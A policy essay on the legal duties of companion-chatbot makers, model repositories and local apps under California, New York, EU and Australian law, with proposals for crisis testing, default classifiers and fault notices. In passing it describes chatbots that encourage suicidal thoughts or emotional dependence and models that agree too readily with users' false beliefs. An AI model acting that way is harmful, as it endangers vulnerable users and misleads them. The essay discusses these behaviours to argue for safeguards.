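The maker of a local companion app could comply with most of the law. The app could include a classifier and show a crisis line without sending the conversation anywhere. The annual report is harder, because the maker would not know how many referrals the app had shown. The app could send back only the count, but people who chose it for privacy might object even to that. If the app is open source, users could remove the classifier, and the law doesn't address whether the maker would then be responsible.

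General programs such as Ollama are hard to classify. With a suitable model and a system prompt describing a devoted partner, such a program can do everything in the definition, but some people use it only to write software. A court could decide that its maker offers a companion chatbot platform because the program can be used as one, or that the user creates the companion. The second reading seems more natural when the program comes without a character or a memory of earlier chats, and less natural if its maker adds them.

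Publishing weights alone seems to fall outside California's law, but a developer that also puts a chat window on its website may be an operator of that window. The state has not placed duties on repositories as such, although Australia has.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, is similar on this point. It covers anyone who operates or provides an AI companion for a user, and it also requires a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts.

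### California's next law for children

In September 2026 California's governor signed a second law, known as Adam's Law (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). It defines an operator as someone who makes a companion chatbot available. The definition omits the word "platform", which makes it slightly harder for the maker of a local app to argue that it offers only software. The law's main duties start in July 2027.

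Operators must either determine users' ages, using signals from the operating system or app store, or give everyone the protections meant for children, which a local app without accounts could do. By default, the app must limit a child to an hour per session and two hours a day, and it must not carry conversations over between chats, except for information needed for the child's safety. Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent three chatbot behaviors that ordinary refusal tests do not check for: expressing romantic interest in a child, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, and discouraging the child from confiding in an adult.

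If an operator determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line from the device, or do both. An app on a private machine could offer the crisis-line option without a server. An earlier draft, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), would have required operators to notify a linked parent within 12 hours. The final version is easier for local apps to follow, but it allows an operator to offer only the crisis-line option, which depends entirely on the child choosing to use it.

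The new law also deletes SB 243's duties towards users whom operators know to be minors. California laws normally take effect in the January after the governor signs them, so in the first half of 2027 operators may have no duty under either law to remind teenagers to take breaks.

### Europe's new product liability rules

European Union legislation has settled some of the questions the Florida court had to decide. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It defines software as a product, whether run on the user's device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Damage includes death and medically recognised harm to a person's psychological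 health.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it. The maker of a companion app would struggle to argue that it could not foresee lonely or suicidal people using it.

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Its recitals, the explanatory passages before the rules, add that posting such software on an open repository does not in itself put it on the market. Supplying the software for a price is commercial, and so is supplying it in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

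Under the recitals, a company that builds this kind of free software into its own commercial product is liable for defects in the software, while the people who gave it away are not. If Chai released its app in Europe today, still built on GPT-J, an injured family could claim against Chai for faults already in the model, but probably not against EleutherAI. This liability gives a company a good reason to test an open-weight model on conversations about suicide before choosing it.

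If the component's developer supplied it commercially, the family can claim against both companies. Unlike Garcia under the second Florida rule, they do not have to show that the developer took a substantial part in building the component into the app. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then puts it on the market also becomes its manufacturer, and this could include a company that sells a fine-tuned companion model.

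It is much less clear whether the exclusion covers a company such as OpenAI or Meta when it gives weights away. The company charges nothing for the weights, but it may publish them to attract customers to its other services, and a court could see that as commercial activity. It is also debatable whether weights count as open-source software when the developer withholds the training code and data, or when the licence restricts how people may use the weights. A non-profit that publishes everything under a free licence has the strongest claim to the exclusion.

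Which rules apply also depends on the release date. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, so the older rules cover that release, but the new rules cover a companion app that includes the model and comes onto the market in 2027.

Someone who runs a model on their own may have no one to claim against. Suppose a hobbyist releases a free model modified for role-play, and volunteers provide the program that runs it. Neither has sold anything or built the other's work into a commercial product. If the model encourages a user's suicidal thoughts, the directive probably gives the family no claim, though the maker of a paid app containing the same model would be liable.

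## Model repositories and local apps: Australia's rules and what distributors can do

California's companion chatbot laws put duties on whoever offers the chatbot, and probably don't cover a developer or website that only offers model weights for download. Australia explicitly regulates many of those websites. Its strictest rules for them concern child abuse and terrorism material, and a newer code covers material about self-harm.

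### Which websites Australia regulates

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, set the first rules in 2024. Its *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) defines a *model distribution platform* as an online service whose purposes include making machine learning models available and which lets users upload models.

Hugging Face meets both conditions. Ollama's website probably does too, because users can publish models there. A developer whose site offers only its own models doesn't meet the second condition, so OpenAI could publish gpt-oss that way without becoming such a platform. LM Studio is mainly a program that downloads models from Hugging Face, so most of the duties would fall on Hugging Face.

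Under the notes to the definition, the models and their pages are part of the platform. Text that someone generates with a downloaded model generally is not, unless the platform stores it or gives access to it. Platforms that also let visitors run a model on the site stay in this category and avoid the heavier duties for high-risk generative AI services. A teenager who talks to a companion model on a repository's website could therefore have less legal protection than one who uses the same model in a companion app.

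### Duties on child abuse and terrorism material

The 2024 standard took effect on 22 December that year, according to eSafety's *Registration of the Designated Internet Services Standard* (2024). A model distribution platform has these main duties:

- Its terms must forbid illegal uses. They must also require account holders to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that a model they upload will generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material.
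- It must enforce those terms when it learns of a breach, for instance by removing a model or closing an account.
- If it learns that someone has used one of its models to generate such material, it must take appropriate action, which can include limiting access to the model.
- It must have systems that disrupt and deter attempts to use the platform for such material.
- It must give users a way to report problems, and must alert the authorities if material on the platform points to a serious and immediate threat to someone's life or safety in Australia.

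The third duty seems to apply even when the person ran the model on a private computer. The platform has no access to that computer, but it can stop others from downloading the model.

Hugging Face has already changed its terms because of this standard. In late 2025, eSafety announced that Australians had downloaded models from sites like Hugging Face and used them to create child sexual exploitation material, including depictions of real children. After eSafety raised concerns, Hugging Face began to require all account holders, apparently including those outside Australia, to reduce the risk that their models would be misused in this way.

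A company that breaches the standard risks a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million, which eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards Regulatory Guidance* (2025) calculates as 30,000 penalty units at A$330 each, multiplied by five for a corporation. Smaller sites may not realise that the rules apply to them. eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026) includes a message telling one service what it might have to do if it belongs to this category.

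### The code that covers self-harm

Industry associations drafted the second set of rules, which eSafety has enforced since March 2026. eSafety (2026) says the rules are meant to protect children from pornography, high-impact violence, and material on self-harm, suicide or disordered eating. Repositories and many chatbots fall under eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025). The table, based on a February 2025 draft of that code, compares a repository with a chatbot service that has a high or moderate risk of generating restricted material for children.

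| Duty | Repository | Chatbot service |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Tell customers to obey Australian content laws | Set clear rules on restricted material |
| Enforcement | Act proportionately on known breaches, for example with a warning or suspension, and have a process for escalating reports | Enforce its rules |
| Complaints | Offer an email address or web form, with information about the law and eSafety | Offer reporting tools, inside the service if the risk is high |
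| Dealings with eSafety | Reply promptly, and report on compliance when asked | Report when asked and disclose significant changes; reply promptly if the risk is high |
| Risk assessment | None | Usually required |
| Age checks | None | Required at high risk, where feasible |
| Preventing harmful outputs and testing models | None | Required at moderate risk, unless the service checks ages instead |
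| Safety staff | None | Enough skilled people to oversee safety |
| Details of counselling and support | None | Required at high risk |

A repository can meet its duties with a paragraph in its terms, a contact form, and someone to answer complaints and eSafety's letters. Under the code, its existing terms may already be enough. None of the listed duties cover how a model replies to a child who mentions suicide.

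The 2024 standard makes uploaders responsible for reducing the risk of child abuse material, but the code has no equivalent duty for self-harm. Adding one would be the simplest way for Australia to extend its repository rules to crisis behaviour. A model that answers a suicidal adult with a cold refusal would still break no rule, because the code covers only children's exposure to harmful material.

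The code gives chatbot companies a useful incentive to add good filters, because doing so can reduce their other duties. A service is not classed as high-risk if its controls make it very unlikely to generate restricted material. For a general-purpose model, eSafety expects those controls to include classifiers on users' prompts and the model's outputs.

The code is harder to apply to a companion app that runs entirely on the user's own machine, because the rules cover online services. If such an app does count as one, its maker may be able to use the code's guidance, under which a provider that can't see or control parts of its model can rely on other available measures. For example, the maker could use a filter on the device, even though it can't read the chats.

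Enforcement is slower under the code than under the standard. eSafety first orders a company to comply, and can seek a penalty if the company ignores the order. It issued the first such order two months after the code began, to an Argentinian service that makes fake nude images and had nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month. Neither that case nor the one involving Hugging Face was about self-harm.

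### Australia's new duty of care and the EU's AI Act

On 25 November 2026 Australia's Parliament passed a broader law, the Digital Duty of Care Act. Companies that fail to prevent foreseeable harms could face fines in the billions, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*, reports a maximum fine of 5% of global revenue and a right for users to sue. Platforms must assess their risks in writing every year and better protect under-18s from material on suicide and eating disorders, according to Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*.

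Australia's Digital Duty of Care legislation covers companies that provide chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*. The lower house also added a provision on emotional dependence, which most rules about harmful content ignore. Services would have to protect children from chatbots designed to simulate intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*.

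The new law's effect on repositories is less clear. In May, the Department of Infrastructure's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026) proposed regulating all online service providers in proportion to their risk. Under the draft that followed, providers would have to ensure a safe online environment as far as "reasonably practicable", according to Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026). If a duty worded like that covers repositories, the dispute will be over which measures are practicable for a website that never receives users' conversations with the models.

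The EU's AI Act does little for users in distress when a developer publishes an open model. Developers who release a general-purpose model under a free and open licence must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but they are exempt from most documentation duties. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", whose developers must assess and reduce serious risks, including risks to public health. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

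Most models that people run at home are far below that threshold. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. For a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, that gives 7.2 × 10²³, about a fourteenth of the threshold. The Act also bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age or disability in ways that cause significant harm. That ban could apply to a manipulative companion app, but it is hard to apply to a file of weights.

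### What Hugging Face, Ollama and LM Studio do now

eSafety's *Hugging Face* links to the company's terms of service, content policy, code of conduct and a way to report content. Hugging Face doesn't remove models merely because they no longer refuse requests, and researchers have counted thousands of such models on the site. Uploaders can tag a model as unsuitable for some audiences. They can also state which model theirs is based on and whether it is a fine-tuned, merged or quantised version. If these details are correct, visitors can trace a derivative back to its original.

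Ollama's catalogue has included both models with "uncensored" in their names and safety classifiers such as Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard. To use a classifier, the user has to find it and write or install software that connects it to the chat.

Hugging Face, Ollama and LM Studio don't normally check a user's age before a download, whatever age limits their terms set. People can download most public models from Hugging Face and use Ollama and LM Studio locally without an account. Both programs work offline once the model is on the computer.

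Ollama lets whoever packages a model include a system prompt, and LM Studio lets users write and save their own. A model's developer can also put a default prompt in the template that comes with the weights. For example, Qwen2.5's template includes a default line identifying the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant, which is used if the app gives no other instructions. Developers could add a line there about what to do when someone mentions suicide. Neither Ollama nor LM Studio appears to come with a crisis banner.

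### Age signals from the operating system

Age checks normally need accounts, but a California law may soon give local apps another way to learn whether a user is a child. AB 1043, signed in October 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It requires operating system makers to ask for the user's age or date of birth when someone sets up an account on a device. The operating system then sends apps one of four age groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or adult. App developers must request this signal, and the law treats those who receive it as knowing the user's age group.

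If a companion app learned from the signal that its user was 14, it could switch off romantic role-play, show a helpline more readily and apply stricter filters, all on the device without a server. App makers could rebuild part of an age check this way. Receiving the signal would also make it harder for an app's maker to claim that it didn't know children were using the app, which matters under California's second companion law from July 2027.

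The signal is only as accurate as the age someone entered. A child who borrows a parent's laptop will look like an adult, even if the parent set it up honestly. It is also less clear how well the system will work for programs that people download directly from the maker's website, as many do with Ollama and LM Studio. If a program is open source, a determined teenager can find a version that ignores the signal. The signal will probably help most in ordinary companion apps from an app store.

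### The argument from control

The main argument against placing duties on distributors goes like this:

1. No one can have a duty to control something that is beyond their control.
2. Once someone has downloaded a model, the distributor can't control that copy.
3. Therefore, the distributor has no duty to protect people who use downloaded models.

The first two steps are mostly right, but they support only the conclusion that the distributor has no duty to control the copy. It may still have other duties that protect the same people.

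Before release, the developer has complete control over the model and can test it, train it further or decide not to publish it. Because the developer knows it will lose this control afterwards, it has a reason to take more care beforehand. Similarly, a company tests a satellite more thoroughly on the ground because it can't send an engineer to repair it after launch.

After a model is first downloaded, its repository still controls what the model's page displays, how easily people can find the model and whether anyone else can download it from the site. Under Australia's 2024 standard, learning about misuse elsewhere can already oblige a platform to act on its own site. The government took a similar view when it planned the new duty of care. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *Digital duty of care*, its issues paper accepted that measures should depend partly on a service's opportunity to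 address risks "in the chain of service provision".

The second step is also weaker for app makers. Many apps update themselves, so their makers can change how the app handles a model long after the user downloaded it.

A developer can predict that many people will run its chat model in 4-bit form and that some will talk to it about suicide, even though it can't foresee everything others will do with its weights. EleutherAI, for example, could hardly have tested GPT-J for every companion app that might use it. How much a distributor should do depends on what it can find out, what it still controls, how burdensome a measure would be and whether it is likely to help.

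### Duties before release

Publishing the results of crisis tests is the easiest duty to justify for the developer of a finished chat model, because the developer can test the model before anyone else uses it. At VERA-MH's estimate of about $220 per test, testing three sizes of a model, each in its original form and at 4 bits, would cost around $1,320, which is negligible for a company that can afford to train them.

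Scores would help app makers choose between models, and developers who had to publish them would have a reason to fix problems first. Some developers would probably train for the test and neglect what it doesn't measure, such as eating disorders and false beliefs, which is a reason to use several tests and change them from time to time. For a model with no safety training, such as GPT-J, saying so clearly would be more useful than publishing a score.

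Developers can also train models to make referrals that work in more places. A model could learn to ask which country the user is in, give emergency numbers, which rarely change, and suggest contacting a particular person nearby. Someone whose computer is offline may still have a phone or a neighbour. Judging from the Oxford warmth training, a fairly small set of examples could probably train a model to do this.

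Helpline numbers are better kept outside the model's weights. An app could include a list of helplines for 170 countries. Even at 500 characters per country, the list would be less than 100 kilobytes, and the app could update it without sending any part of a conversation. Training would still matter for people who use the model in a program without such a list.

### Defaults in the app

App makers are in the best position to provide a default system prompt and a classifier. They can't identify the users who need this protection, but they don't have to if it is on by default. A 150-word prompt costs nothing to distribute and uses about 200 tokens, or 5% of Ollama's smallest default context window. However, a prompt alone may fail when the user asks the model to stay in character, as the smaller gpt-oss model's weak results on following system messages suggest.

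A small classifier that only displays a helpline is a reasonable default for a companion app. It makes less sense as a default for a program that people use mainly to write code, where a short prompt and an optional classifier may be enough.

In a companion app, the classifier should be on by default, since a person in crisis is unlikely to go looking for it. Adults should be able to turn it off. The app could also let users choose, while they are well, a 24-hour delay before it turns off. Someone who often makes impulsive decisions at night might welcome that.

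### Labelling and removing derivatives

A model's name or description often shows that someone has removed its refusals, but repositories rarely know how the model responds to a person in distress. A model can keep its refusals and still agree too readily with false beliefs, as the Oxford warm models did, and one without refusals might respond kindly to someone who is suicidal. A label that says only "uncensored" is therefore less informative than a crisis test score, and some users will take it as a recommendation.

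Making every hobbyist pay for a test would be unreasonable. At $220 each, testing all of the roughly 2,700 derivatives found for four small models would cost about $594,000, and many probably have hardly any users. A large repository could instead test the 100 most popular role-play models itself for about $22,000. It could put the score on each tested model's page and mark the rest as untested. Quantised copies could link to the original's result, with a note that compression may have changed the model's behaviour.

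Removing a model is more drastic, and may not reduce harm much if other sites offer the same file. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that after the AI site CivitAI banned deepfake models, people appear to have uploaded many of them to Hugging Face as part of an archive. A separate tool then made the archive easy to search. If every large site had strict rules, users could move to forums and file-sharing networks that have no labels.

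Removal can still help, because many people will not search further for a model that is missing from the usual place. Australia's draft duty of care law, the Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), relied on a similar idea. It would have let eSafety order app stores to remove apps designed mainly to generate fake nude images, and search engines to remove links to them. When the concern is how a model responds to users in crisis, repositories should probably reserve removal for models whose makers intend them to encourage self-harm or refuse to correct a description that presents a dangerous model as safe support. Other models with poor scores need a prominent warning more than a ban.

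### Telling people about a better version

When a developer fixes a serious fault, people with the old version need to hear about it. On Hugging Face, an uploader can link an old model's page to its replacement, but people who have already downloaded the model may never visit that page again. Developers can build a mailing list by requiring people to share their contact details before downloading. For a companion model, that list would also identify people who may be lonely or unwell, and a leak could hurt them.

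The app can notify users of faults with much less risk to privacy. It could regularly download a complete list of models with known faults and check the user's files against it on the device. The distributor would learn that somebody had downloaded the list, but not which models that person had. The notice might read, "This version often misses signs of suicidal thoughts. A corrected version is available." It should also mention any change in the model's personality.

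Ollama or LM Studio could build this with little work, though somebody would have to maintain the list. It would not reach people who keep their computers offline.

### Monitoring, escalation and recall

A distributor should not have to monitor conversations on private machines. It doesn't receive them, and could only do so by making the software send chats to its servers, which would take away the privacy that draws many people to local models. Escalation depends on monitoring, so a distributor can't reasonably have a duty to escalate either.

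A company that distributes models becomes the provider when it runs one itself, as when someone chats with a model in Ollama's cloud or on a repository's own website. There is no good reason to excuse it from a provider's duties in those conversations because its other users run models at home. Australia's lighter treatment of repositories that also run models is therefore hard to defend.

Distributors can only partly recall a model. A repository can withdraw the file, and an app could refuse to load any copy on a list of dangerous models. But a company that can disable files on people's computers could misuse that power, and users of open-source apps could remove the block. Suddenly losing an AI companion may also distress someone attached to it. A warning when the model loads would keep most of the block's benefit and leave the decision to the user.

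### Volunteers, privacy and adult choice

Heavy duties would be hardest to meet for people with the least money. Hugging Face can hire a safety team, but a student who uploads an experiment can't, and a volunteer who maintains a free chat program may stop doing so. Australia's 2024 standard partly addresses this by requiring "appropriate" steps and taking a service's scale and reach into account. A similar rule for crisis behaviour could apply only to models with more than a certain number of downloads, or to apps that charge money or present themselves as companions.

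The inquiry into Australia's new law also covered privacy and cost, according to the contents of the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026). For local apps, most of the useful measures can avoid the privacy problem because they run entirely on the device. An age signal is the most intrusive of them, but it can be limited to an age group.

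The objection based on adult choice is stronger, since many adults chose a local model to avoid supervision. A default filter respects that choice only if they can change or remove it. The case for firmer limits is stronger for children, who haven't had the chance to make the same informed choice and whose parents may not know the program is installed.
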